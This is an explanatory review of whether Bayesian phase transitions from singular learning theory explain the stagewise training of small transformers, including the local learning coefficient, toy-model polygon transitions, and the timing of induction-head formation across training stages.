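# Do Bayesian phase transitions explain the developmental stages of transformers and the rise of induction heads?

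## What is a Bayesian phase transition, and what would it mean for one to lie behind a jump in training?

Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. According to the theory, Bayesian learning in such a model can go through a phase transition, in which most of the probability stays on one kind of solution for a while as data accumulates, then moves to a different kind over a fairly narrow range of sample sizes.

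Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary way to train a neural network, adjusts the parameters in many small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error. The loss sometimes stays level for a long time and then drops suddenly, leaving the network able to do something it could not do before. Researchers who train neural networks call this change a "phase transition", which is a different use of the term from the Bayesian one. A well-known example in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, is the appearance of induction heads. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predict that the token that came after it will come next again.

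SGD moves a single point through parameter space, so it has no probability distribution that could jump. Some researchers nevertheless conjecture that Bayesian phase transitions underlie sudden drops in the loss during training. For transformers, two weaker claims can be true even if that conjecture is false: training happens in distinct stages, and those stages coincide with changes in the geometry of the loss.

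### The posterior and the local learning coefficient

Let w be a network's parameters and Lₙ(w) its average loss on n training samples, where the loss on a sample is minus the log of the probability the network assigns to it. Bayes' rule combines the samples with a prior φ(w) to give the posterior, a distribution over parameters proportional to exp(−n·Lₙ(w))·φ(w). As n grows, parameters that fit the samples badly lose posterior probability exponentially.

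In a textbook model such as linear regression, the posterior tightens into a bell curve around the best parameter. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and every small change of parameter changes the model's output (formally, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere). Neural networks fail both conditions and are therefore singular. In many of them, scaling up a neuron's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights to match leaves the output unchanged. This freedom exists almost everywhere in parameter space and is not very interesting. The mathematician Daniel Murfet explained to Filan, in the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that the more interesting fact is that different solutions have different amounts and kinds of freedom.

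The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures this. It is defined at a local minimum w₀ of the population loss L (the loss averaged over the true data distribution). As a tolerance ε shrinks to zero, the volume of the set of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε shrinks, to leading order, like ε raised to the power λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor.

Two losses with two parameters each show the difference. For L = w₁² + w₂², the set of parameters with loss below ε is a disc of radius √ε, so its area is proportional to ε and λ = 1. For L = w₁²·w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, the area near the origin scales as ε to the power ¼, and λ = ¼. Dividing ε by 10,000 shrinks the first area by a factor of 10,000 but the second by only a factor of 10. A lower LLC therefore means that more of the nearby parameter space has low loss, and such a solution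 is called more degenerate or, in the usual shorthand, simpler. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that a steep quadratic bowl and a shallow one have the same LLC, half the number of parameters, even though their curvature differs.

### Why the posterior jumps

To compare solutions, divide parameter space into regions and ask how much posterior mass each one holds. The free energy of a region W is minus the log of its mass before normalisation:

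Fₙ(W) = −log ∫ exp(−n·Lₙ(w))·φ(w) dw, with the integral taken over W.

Low free energy means high mass. Watanabe's free energy formula gives its value when n is large:

Fₙ(W) ≈ n·L + λ·log n + c.

Here L is the loss at the best point of the region, λ is the LLC there, and c collects the lower-order terms, including the effect of the prior. The first term measures fit. The second term follows from the volume law. A point whose loss exceeds the minimum by δ has weight exp(−n·δ), so only points with δ below about 1/n contribute much. Their volume is about (1/n) to the power λ, and the negative log of that volume is λ·log n.

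Now take a region α around a simple solution with high loss and a region β around a complex solution with low loss. The difference in free energy, β minus α, is

n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc,

where ΔL is negative and Δλ is positive. With few samples the complexity term can outweigh the loss term, the difference is positive, and α holds more mass. But doubling n doubles the loss term and adds only about 0.69·Δλ to the complexity term. At some critical sample size the difference passes through zero, and beyond it β holds more. Since the odds between the regions depend exponentially on the difference, a modest change in n around that point can carry most of the mass across.

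The formula is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as n goes to infinity, but a transition happens at a finite n. Nothing in the theory guarantees that the neglected terms are small at that n. Murfet told Filan that it had been reasonable to doubt whether the jumps occur even in toy systems.

### Pentagon to hexagon

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked this in a network small enough to analyze by hand. It receives six numbers, only one of them non-zero at a time, compresses them to two, and tries to reconstruct the original six. Its weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, one for each input, and each input also has a bias, for 18 parameters in total. They proved that certain regular polygons formed by the arrows are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. In the 6-gon, all six arrows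 point to the corners of a hexagon. In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input.

For these two shapes, the LLC is half the number of parameter directions that change the loss. Only rotating the whole 6-gon leaves its loss unchanged, so 17 of the 18 directions count and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow (two parameters) and its bias (one) can also vary freely, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 14/2 = 7.

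| | 5-gon | 6-gon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC (λ) | 7 | 8.5 | +1.5 |
| Loss (L) | 0.06874 | 0.04819 | −0.02055 |
| Constant (c) | 3.62417 | 6.37767 | +2.7535 |

The constants come from the prior, a bell curve centred on zero that penalises large parameters, so it penalises the 6-gon more because the 6-gon needs longer arrows. Chen and colleagues concede that the constant terms are not well understood in general, and their figure for the 5-gon is, strictly speaking, a lower bound. With these values the free energies cross where −0.02055·n + 1.5·log n + 2.7535 = 0, which gives n = 601. The same expression puts the odds at about six to one for the 5-gon over the 6-gon at n = 500, and about six to one for the 6-gon at n = 700. The "jump" in this small model is therefore spread across a couple of hundred samples.

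To see whether this happens, the authors sampled the posterior directly with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. For each sample size they generated ten datasets, drew 3,000 parameter settings for each, and sorted the settings by number of corners and number of positive biases. The shift from 5-gons to 6-gons appeared between n = 600 and n = 700, which matches the theory's numerical prediction. Below about n = 400 the sorting became unreliable, and they advise against reading much into the match there. It helped that they already knew which solutions to look for.

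### Estimating the LLC when algebra fails

For most networks nobody can derive λ exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by letting a sampler wander around a trained parameter w₀ and recording how much the loss rises:

estimate of λ = n·β·(average loss along the walk − loss at w₀), with β = 1/log n.

The factor β flattens the posterior so that the walk explores a wider region. In a quadratic bowl with d parameters, the average rise in loss is about d/2 divided by n·β, so multiplying by n·β gives d/2, the correct value. In a more degenerate landscape, the sampler reaches low-loss points more easily, so the estimate is lower. The sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each update combines a gradient step computed on a small batch of data, a pull back towards w₀, and random noise.

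Mathematicians know the true values for deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no non-linearity between them, and the estimates matched those values in models of up to 100 million parameters. It is unclear how accurate the estimates are for other networks. Murfet told Filan that deep linear networks are less degenerate than real ones in important ways. He also said that for language models he trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute value, which is most likely wrong.

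The definition also requires w₀ to be a local minimum. If nearby parameters have lower loss, the volume of parameters within ε of w₀'s loss does not shrink to zero with ε, so there is no exponent to measure. This is usually the case for a network in the middle of training. The sampler can then move to parameters with lower loss, and the estimate may even turn negative, as it did for some of the most degenerate polygons that Chen and colleagues studied. When they measured known polygons one at a time, they tuned the step size and threw out any run that spent more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. That gave 7.7 for the 5-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon, close to the exact 7 and 8.5. They could not do this tuning along a training run, because they did not know in advance which polygon would come next. Hoogland and colleagues still apply the estimator throughout the training of transformers.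 They get stable estimates with a strong enough pull towards w₀, but say that why this works is an open question.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues then trained the same toy network with SGD on 1,000 samples. They define a dynamical transition as a stretch of training in which the parameters start near one critical point and end near another, with no third critical point on the way. Some runs started near a 4-gon, and 400 others started at samples from the posterior at n = 100. The loss settled on plateaus that matched the polygons in the catalogue, and in the transitions between plateaus the loss fell while the estimated LLC rose.

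Bayesian transitions also go in this direction, from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity. This motivates the conjecture: "The dynamical transitions α→β encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents." A Bayesian antecedent is a Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions. The conjecture requires only that one exist at some sample size. It does not require SGD to behave like a sampler from the posterior, and how sample size relates to training time is a separate problem.

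The authors state that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition. The posterior can shift between regions that are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier, and SGD may never move between them. For example, they never saw SGD go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, though they allow that it might do so rarely. This does not contradict the hypothesis, which is only that jumps in training have Bayesian transitions behind them. But it does mean that the Bayesian transition they confirmed best by sampling has no observed counterpart in training.

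A counterexample would look like a drop in both the loss and the LLC. Without the constant terms, the free energies of the old and new solutions cross only when n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL. When the loss falls, the right-hand side is positive only if the LLC rises. If the loss, LLC and constant all fall, the new solution has the lower free energy at every sample size, so the posterior does not switch from the old solution to the new one as n grows. The case is less clear if the LLC falls but the constant rises, because the constant can produce a crossing at small n, where the formula is least reliable.

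How did the toy transitions do? Chen and colleagues list eight, six of them between variants of the 4-gon. In their notation each plus sign marks a positive bias on an unused arrow, and each minus sign marks a corner with a bias so negative that the network no longer represents that input. For each transition they plotted the two free energy curves, constants included, and looked for a crossing. Six passed:

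- 4⁺⁻⁻→4⁻
- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻→4⁺⁻ and then 4⁺⁻→4
- 4⁺⁺⁻→4⁺, then 4⁺→5, then 5→5⁺

The other two, 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻→4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻→4⁻⁻, were inconclusive. Their predicted crossings fall at such small n that slight changes in the LLC or the constants could remove them.

"Passed" here means that a calculation gave the expected result, which is weaker evidence than the sampling for the hexagon. The LLCs of the 4-gons in these plots are SGLD estimates, and some are rough. The estimate for the 4⁺-gon is 5.8 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 4→5 crossing that starts from the 4⁺-gon lies near n = 380 (or 327 without the constants), inside the range where the authors distrust their sorting of posterior samples. The exact values put the 5→5⁺ crossing at roughly n = 1,600, which is more samples than SGD had to train on, and by then the 6-gon holds far more mass than either shape. The paper counts this as a transition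 because its definition requires only that two regions swap places in the ranking by mass, even if neither ranks first.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but still calls its link to stagewise SGD training, including in transformers, conjectural. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a small Bayesian model. This gives researchers a well-specified object to measure at every checkpoint, but it assumes that the Bayesian description holds locally and does not show that the posterior would ever move from one checkpoint's neighbourhood to the next. Murfet told Filan that no rigorous argument leads from jumps in the posterior to jumps in SGD. One might predict such jumps in SGD if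 the two learning processes are similar, but the prediction has to be tested.

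## Do the stages found in small transformers line up with the appearance of induction heads?

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked when induction heads appeared in 34 language models during training. Every ordinary model with more than one layer acquired these heads early, during a short period when it also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Two years later, Hoogland and colleagues trained a small transformer of the same kind and divided its training into stages using only the estimated LLC. If changes in the LLC track what a network is learning, some of the stage boundaries should fall when the induction heads form.

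### How an induction head works

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head compares a query computed from the current token with a key computed from each earlier token, and copies information from the positions whose keys best match the query.

Suppose the text contains the tokens A B and, some way further on, A again. An induction head predicts B with the help of a head in an earlier layer:

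1. A previous-token head looks one position back from B and adds a record to B's position that the preceding token was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from A. The key at B's position now includes the record of A, so the two match.
3. The induction head copies B forward, which raises the predicted probability that B comes next.

The two heads form an induction circuit. It works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised word pairs are useless. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot build the circuit, because its heads can compare the current token with B but have no information about what came before B.

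### The phase change

The models ranged from small ones with one to six layers to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Some of the small models contained only attention heads, and the rest also had multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, so a more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra context. The gain was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) before the change and about 0.4 nats afterwards. It stayed there for the rest of training and differed little between a two-layer model and the largest one. In their main text, they place the change between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, but they give 1 to 3 billion for the small models.

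The loss curve has a bump in the same window, where it falls more steeply than just before. One-layer models have no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. Predictions of individual words also change as one would expect from induction heads. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" where the name had appeared earlier in the text. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

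This evidence is correlational, and for the largest models it is rather coarse. Each snapshot of those models was saved at twice the training step of the previous one, so only about one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a common cause could produce both changes. Perhaps models first learn at this point to make heads in different layers work together, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form at the same time.

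For small models they have causal evidence too. They changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = σ(α)·kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))·kⱼ₋₁.

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ squashes it to between 0 and 1. A single layer now has access to what preceded B, so the model no longer needs a previous-token head. With this "smeared key", one-layer models went through the phase change and two-layer models went through it earlier. In a separate experiment, they removed heads from the small models at test time. In models with only attention heads, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. They consider the same experiment only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they did not run it in full on the large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work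 internally, explains that removing a head shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, whereas the smeared key changes when the circuit can form and so tests whether its formation produces the ability.

Olsson and colleagues use "phase change" descriptively, not in the Bayesian sense, and compare it loosely to ice melting. They remark that it must correspond to "some very large feature in the loss landscape", but they did not measure one.

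Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the early appearance of induction heads, but not within a fixed range of token counts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size and context length predict the onset (predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986), while model size makes no significant difference. This may be why models of such different sizes changed together in the 2022 work, since they had the same context length and, early on, the same number of tokens per step. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained small models after removing or repeating the training samples with the most influence on induction heads, at most 10% of the total. Removal delayed both the heads and in-context learning, and repetition sped both up, but removing or repeating random samples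 had no such effect. They describe the heads as developing steadily as tokens accumulate, which fits less well with a sudden jump. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, could detect two-thirds of the final induction heads in three larger models within the first 0.3–2% of training. But the early and final sets overlapped by only about a third, because some early heads faded and others joined late. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found separate steps even in a model simple enough for mathematical analysis. They reduced an induction head to three parameters and proved that these emerge in a fixed order.

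### Dividing a training run by its LLC

Hoogland and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer. One is a language model with two layers, eight attention heads per layer, no MLPs and about 3.4 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of English text.

The other transformer, with about 52,000 parameters, does linear regression in context. Each input is a list of up to eight pairs (x, y), where x is four numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights change from list to list, so the network has to work them out from the earlier pairs to predict the next y.

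Their method for finding stages borrows from the Bayesian picture, in which the LLC should hold steady between two phase transitions. They expect changes in larger networks to be more gradual, but still separated by brief pauses, and they look for these pauses as follows:

1. Estimate the LLC at many checkpoints.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through noisy points.
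3. Compute the slope of this curve with respect to the logarithm of training time, since the LLC changes more slowly later in training.
4. Place a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero. Where the slope only comes close to zero, place one at the point where it is flattest, provided that its size is below a chosen threshold.

Once someone has set the amount of smoothing, the threshold and the spacing of checkpoints, the procedure runs without further judgement, but different settings can give different stages. The researchers note that the last stage of the language model could be split further, but they draw no conclusion from this because the estimates are noisy late in training.

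For the language model, the procedure gives five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position; common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
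| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads; in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

The last column comes from separate measurements. By the end of LM1, the model's predictions are close to the best possible for a model that sees only the current token. Deleting its information about token positions barely changes the loss during LM1, but increases it from LM2 onwards. During LM2, the model also gets much better at completing words that the tokeniser splits into several pieces, such as "L/in/ux".

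The regression transformer also has five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The model learns to predict zero, the best guess without looking at the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learns to use the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Both trends continue, and the shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
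| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | Nothing identified |

Here the LLC rises during LR2 and falls markedly over LR3 and LR4. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the shrinking weights explain part of the fall, since a weight of zero can stop other parameters from affecting the output. They do not know whether the shrinking explains all of it.

The table also simplifies the regression stages, because one stage can contain several changes. In-context learning appears in the first half of LR2. In the second half, the model stops improving on later pairs and its input embeddings begin to collapse into fewer dimensions. The LLC curve has no plateau between these developments, so they fall within the same stage.

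### Where the induction circuit falls

The single phase change that Olsson and colleagues describe spans two stages of the language model, LM3 and LM4. Two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token over both stages. Two second-layer heads begin to behave as induction heads in LM4, and the in-context learning score drops as they do. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study of the same model, numbers the previous-token heads 0.1 and 0.4 and the induction heads 1.6 and 1.7. Hoogland and colleagues count from one instead of zero, so they call these heads 1:2, 1:5, 2:7 and 2:8.

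Preparation for the circuit starts much earlier. A composition score measures how strongly one head reads from the part of the model's internal state that another head writes to. The scores between the future induction heads and first-layer heads start to rise near the beginning of LM2, thousands of steps before the attention patterns change. Later they stay up for the two previous-token heads and drop for other first-layer heads. The model also learns common token sequences during this early preparation, and the LLC curve has no boundary separating the two.

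The largest changes in the LLC have little to do with finished induction heads. LM1 and LM2 account for 79% of the total fall in loss, and the LLC rises by 48.9 during them. LM3 and LM4 account for 13% of the fall, with a net LLC rise of about 7. The formation of the induction circuit therefore appears in the LLC curve only as a small dip and a modest rise after most of the growth is over.

The dip in LM3 is the oddest part of the match, because the LLC falls while the loss also falls, which the simple account of a Bayesian transition does not predict. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the dip may reflect interaction between heads, but they have not worked out how. It may not be specific to induction, because the LLC also drops between steps 400 and 900 in a one-layer version of the model, which cannot form the induction circuit. A bump in the loss follows that drop, as it does after the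 dip in LM3. The researchers did not investigate why.

Measured in tokens, the timing agrees only roughly with the earlier work. At about 102,000 tokens per step, LM3 and LM4 run from 0.67 to 1.74 billion tokens, compared with 1 to 3 billion for the small models of 2022. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues is less accurate. For a batch of 100 and a context of 1,024 tokens, it predicts an onset at about 1,400 steps, early in LM2, but the induction heads in this model take shape only after step 8,500. One likely reason is vocabulary size, which Aoyama and colleagues expect to affect the onset. The vocabulary has 5,000 tokens here and about 50,000 in the natural-language models they trained.

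### How good is the match?

The stages are fairly reproducible. Hoogland and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds, which change the initial weights and the order of the data. LM1 to LM4 appeared in every run of the language model. The dip did too, so it is hard to dismiss as noise. LM5 split into further stages in three of the five runs. The regression transformer went through all five of its stages every time. But Hoogland and colleagues show only the loss and the LLC for the additional language models, so we don't know whether induction heads also formed in LM3 and LM4 in those runs. The evidence that the stages match the formation of induction heads therefore comes from a single run.

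Another method of finding the language-model stages partly supported these boundaries. In the first version of *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) also traced how the model's outputs changed over training, projected onto the three directions in which they varied most. This path had distinctive turning points at about 7,000 and 17,700 steps, near the start of LM3 and the end of LM4. The method therefore identified the period in which the induction circuit forms, but missed the boundary within that period and the one at step 900. The researchers later dropped this method from the main text.

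Two simpler measures of the loss landscape each missed three of the four boundaries that the LLC found in the regression run. Both are statistics of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature. Around step 20,000, for instance, curvature began to fall while the LLC was still rising. This is decent evidence that the LLC detects something that curvature does not, though two of the four boundaries are already visible in the loss curve. The paper reports no such comparison for the language model, which is the one in which induction heads form.

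The biggest gap is that nobody has tested whether the match could be due to chance. Hoogland and colleagues found the stages first, then searched for changes in structure and behaviour that coincided with them. Because the stages together cover all of training, some changes would match a stage wherever the boundaries were placed, given enough candidate measurements. They do not report how often randomly placed boundaries would produce equally good matches. This objection applies less to the induction circuit than to the other matches, because earlier work had already given a reason to look for it.

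Even a real match would not show that changes in degeneracy cause the induction circuit to form. Hoogland and colleagues leave the search for a causal connection to future work, but they point out that a change in a network's internal structure would naturally change its complexity, and so its LLC. Training could also change both structure and degeneracy at once.

The paper's titles have not always been this cautious. The 2024 version said that in-context learning emerges "in discrete developmental stages". In February 2025 the paper became *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, although the abstract reported only that the changes coincide. In August 2025 the authors replaced "Drives" with "and", and the final abstract describes the finding as "suggestive evidence" that degeneracy and development are linked.

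## What does measuring each attention head separately add?

A whole model's LLC curve has one value per checkpoint, so it cannot show which heads changed during a stage or whether they changed together. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured each of the 16 heads of the same two-layer language model separately.

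### Restricting the LLC to one head or one kind of text

Divide the network's parameters into v, the weights of one head, and u, all the other weights. The weight-refined LLC keeps u at its trained value and lets only v vary. Let vol(t) be the volume of settings of v, close to the trained one, whose loss is within t of the trained loss. Then

λ = −log₂[vol(t/2) / vol(t)], in the limit as t shrinks to zero.

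Consider the volume of settings whose loss is within t of the trained loss. As with the whole-model LLC, halving t divides this volume by 2 to the power λ. For a head with λ = 10, only about one in a thousand of these settings is also within t/2.

The data-refined LLC uses the same trained network but computes the loss on different text, such as computer code. The two refinements can be combined, for example to measure one head's weights on code alone. The estimator needs only small changes. SGLD moves only the head's weights, and both its gradient steps and the average loss use samples of the chosen text. The definition still requires the trained weights to be a local minimum of the loss on that text, and there is no particular reason to expect this for code if the network was trained on a broad mixture.

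### Which heads the curves separate

Wang and colleagues first classified the heads without using the LLC. They replaced each head's output with its average over the data (mean ablation) and looked for patterns in the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. This confirmed the known previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4) and induction heads (1:6 and 1:7). Head 0:5 attends almost entirely to the current token. The other 11 mostly memorise multigrams, common token sequences that may have gaps, such as "prevent … from".

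The refined LLC curves of the heads start out similar and then diverge. In layer 1, all four clustering algorithms that Wang and colleagues tried separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. The separation is less clear in layer 0, where two clusters put the multigram head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads, and the next head to split off depends on the algorithm. The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye because the standard quality scores did not work well with only eight curves per layer. Clusters fitted to this run mostly carried over to three more runs with different seeds, though a few heads were put in the wrong group.

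The induction heads finish with lower refined LLC values than the multigram heads, which memorise many sequences. This fits the idea that the LLC measures complexity, since an induction head follows one rule while a multigram head stores a long list. Among the multigram heads, the final value also correlates with the number of distinct sequences the head has memorised. But ablation, a simpler method that measures the rise in loss when a head's output comes from an unrelated text, ranks the finished heads in nearly the same order. The refined LLC is mainly useful for the shape of its curve during training, which distinguishes heads 0:5 and 1:6 more clearly than ablation does.

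### Two induction heads that form at different times

At the end of training, heads 1:6 and 1:7 have almost the same refined LLC on the Pile, but on code the value for 1:6 is clearly higher. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition found in code, and tested this by ablating each head. The examples where removing 1:6 does the most damage contain more punctuation and special characters than those for 1:7.

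The code curves also peak at different times, with 1:7's peak several thousand steps before 1:6's. To test whether the heads form at different times, the researchers removed one head at a time and tracked the remaining model's in-context learning score. With either head removed, the score dropped around the peak in the other head's curve. When they measured the two heads' weights together, the curve peaked when the full model's score finished dropping. So, at least in this run, the smooth improvement in in-context learning during LM4 combines the formation of two heads. Two of the four runs developed only one induction head.

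### The multigram circuit

Heads in layer 0 also change roles. Wang and colleagues found this by using a trained one-layer transformer as the source of data, so that the loss measured how far the two-layer model's predictions were from the simpler model's. The resulting LLCs reflect each head's contribution to patterns that one layer can handle, such as simple multigrams. They stayed close to the ordinary refined LLCs early in training and fell below them from around LM3.

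That is unsurprising for heads that become previous-token or induction heads, since they stop predicting simple multigrams. It was more surprising for the multigram heads in layer 0, which ablation had linked to multigrams throughout training. The researchers proposed that these heads stop predicting some simple sequences and start supporting layer-1 heads that predict more complex ones.

Ablation supports this for head 0:7. At step 8,500, removing it makes the model worse at completing words such as "transactions" and "Fitzgerald". By the end of training, removing it instead makes the model worse at predicting closing brackets and quotation marks, which head 1:5 in the next layer also specialises in. Other predictions also move between layers. For example, head 0:0 predicts the "ago" in "years ago" at step 8,500, but head 1:0 does so by the end of training.

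Wang and colleagues tested the link more directly with path patching, which alters the signal along only one route through the network. They replaced the output of the layer-0 multigram heads with its average, but only where it feeds into 1:5. The loss on nested brackets rose, starting at about the time they had predicted for the change of role. The loss on unnested brackets also rose during LM4, but the intervention had little effect on it by the end of LM5. These results confirm the link for bracket matching. For the rest of what they call the multigram circuit, the evidence is the migration of sequences between heads and the composition scores between the two groups, which rise together during LM4.

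### One stage, several local changes

LM3 and LM4 therefore involve much more than the formation of one circuit. Previous-token heads develop, two induction heads form at different times, and multigram heads reorganise. During LM3, the LLCs measured against the one-layer model fall for the multigram heads in layer 0 but rise for the heads in layer 1.

The whole-model LLC is only loosely a sum of such changes. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, prove that when the loss is quadratic, the estimate for a group of components is at most the sum of the members' estimates, and is lower when several components constrain the same outputs. Still, opposing changes can partly cancel, which may explain why two studies differ on the dip in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues found the dip in all five of their repeat runs,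 but some of the additional runs in the head-by-head study have no LM3. Yet in all of those runs, the refined LLCs of the multigram heads begin to fall after LM2. The same local change could be happening each time, with the whole-model LLC dipping only if the other heads' LLCs rise too little to offset it.

The dip may also depend on how one measures it. When Wang and colleagues estimated the whole-model LLC on other kinds of text, the dip flattened out for many of them and began about 1,000 steps earlier for others. They attribute this mainly to a small change in a sampler setting (nβ rose from 23 to 30) rather than to the text. If they are right, the boundaries of LM3 don't reliably show when any transition begins or ends.

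These results weaken the idea that each stage is a single transition. If each induction head formed through its own transition, stage LM4 contains at least two, with no plateau between them in the whole-model curve. This is consistent with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is about moves between critical points of the loss rather than stages. But it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a test would require finding the critical points that each local change connects. Studying one head with the other weights frozen would be a much smaller problem, although in real training the other weights keep changing.

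### Following and changing the circuit through the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, turned the refined LLC into a finer probe, the susceptibility. It measures how a head responds when a particular token becomes slightly more common in a particular context. Up to a constant factor,

susceptibility ≈ (refined LLC on the altered data − refined LLC on the original data) / size of the alteration.

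In practice, they compute it from a single set of SGLD samples, as the covariance between the loss on that token and the overall loss as the head's weights vary. With 16 heads, every token in context gets a list of 16 numbers.

*Embryology of a Language Model* tracks these lists over training. For repeated sequences that an induction head could complete, the susceptibilities stay small until about step 2,000, rise slowly, and then rise quickly at some point before step 10,000. This fits the long preparation already seen in the composition scores.

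The circuit also appears in a principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the lists vary. The first component accounts for 95% of the variance at the end of training and reflects whether the heads as a whole favour or oppose a token. The second accounts for only 2.6% but separates the induction circuit from the other heads in all four runs. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens grows from 2.3% to 6.4%.

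Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used this second component to score training tokens. They then retrained the model with the loss on the tokens most closely tied to induction weighted by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each weight. At weight 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At weights 2 and 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated sequences more strongly than in the unweighted models. The unweighted models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while the models at weight 4 often had three.

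This is good causal evidence about the role of data, but not evidence that degeneracy causes the circuit to form. The removed tokens are mostly repeats of rare sequences, which an induction head is useful for predicting. Removing them from the loss therefore removes the benefit of forming one, whichever theory of training is correct. Testing whether degeneracy is a cause would require changing the loss landscape's degeneracy without also changing how much an induction head helps lower the loss.

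Another experiment by Wang and Murfet comes closer because it targets the LLC itself. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are correctly nested, on data that also allowed a simpler rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the loss terms in the free energy formula cancel and the posterior should favour the rule with the lower LLC. They then looked for strings that would raise one rule's LLC more than the other's.

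Adding strings that are nested except for extra closing brackets at the end raised the LLC of the nesting rule and hardly affected that of the counting rule. All 100 models retrained on this mixture learned to count. The opposite intervention added strings meant to make counting more complex, but these lowered the LLC of both rules, nesting more than counting. The models still moved toward nesting, as intended. Their average accuracy on strings that distinguish the rules, where nesting is correct, rose from 0.31 to 0.50.

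These results from training with SGD fit the Bayesian account, although Wang and Murfet say it is still a hypothesis that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours. The experiment again changed the LLC only by changing the data, so the new strings could have affected training in some other way. It also concerns which solution a model ends up with, not a jump between solutions during training.

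### How reliable are the measurements?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates have the same weaknesses as the whole-model ones. Checkpoints are rarely local minima, and nobody knows the true values for transformers. But they have some confidence that if one head's estimate is higher than another's, its true value is higher too.

The head-by-head study also compares the LLC with the trace of the Hessian, a measure of total curvature, which the earlier work on this language model did not do. The trace detects the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but it misses the start of LM3 and keeps rising after LM4, when the LLC has mostly levelled off. When measured for each head, the trace separates some of the same groups as the LLC, but its curves are noisier. The LLC therefore seems to show the stages and groups more clearly than curvature alone, though the trace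 also reveals some of them.

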